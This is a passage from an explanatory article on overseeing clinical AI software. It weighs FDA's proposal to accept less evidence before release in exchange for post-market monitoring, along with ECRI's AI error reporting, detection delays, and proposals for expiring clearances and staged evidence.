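The detection example is a reason to pool data from several hospitals, but the result will depend on which hospitals join and what they measure. Hospitals that volunteer are likely to have more staff and better records than the rest, and drift may be worst where nobody has time to look for it. Alarm counts would be easy to collect from every participating hospital but would reveal little about missed disease. Confirmed diagnoses would be much more useful but would take much more work to collect.

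ECRI also collects reports of individual problems, and in August it extended its reporting network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Including near misses is an improvement because doctors can report wrong results they catch before anyone is hurt. But the reports are voluntary and, as with FDA's, no one can calculate error rates from them without knowing how often hospitals use each product.

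### Less proof before release, more monitoring after

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises the idea of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The best argument for this is that some faults appear only in use. Tests on stored images can't reveal that doctors will stop reading the alarms after a month, or that a hospital will buy a different scanner next year.

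Monitoring could also be fast. If 100 hospitals each confirmed six cases a month and shared the results, it would take them less than five days to collect the 86 cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. But hardly any hospitals share such results yet, and ECRI's programme is only starting to recruit. A regulator that relaxed its requirements now would lose evidence it already gets before shared monitoring could replace it.

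For some diseases, the delay is unavoidable. A CT scan can confirm a collapsed lung on the same day, but a breast cancer missed at screening may go undiscovered for up to three years. Thousands of women could have had a false all-clear before the first reliable results came in, however many hospitals took part. Monitoring also can't establish whether the patients behind the training images existed or gave their consent, so those checks have to come before release.

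Two proposals would make the exchange safer. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, which would shift the risk of missing evidence from patients to the company. According to epocrates, the researchers who found outcome results for only three of 1,357 devices want evidence in stages: tests on representative past patients before clearance, studies in working hospitals around the time of clearance, and trials of patient outcomes at several centres afterwards. Manufacturers would object that investors won't pay for a product that might lose its authorisation in two years. Hospitals would also have to be ready to remove software their staff relied on.

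The exchange is reasonable for software whose mistakes come to light within days, provided that hospitals have agreed, before the first sale, to share confirmed diagnoses and someone can switch the software off. The pneumonia model might qualify as an aid to radiologists who read every X-ray themselves. If it were meant to clear patients without a doctor, the patients it wrongly cleared would go home, and monitoring would depend on them coming back.
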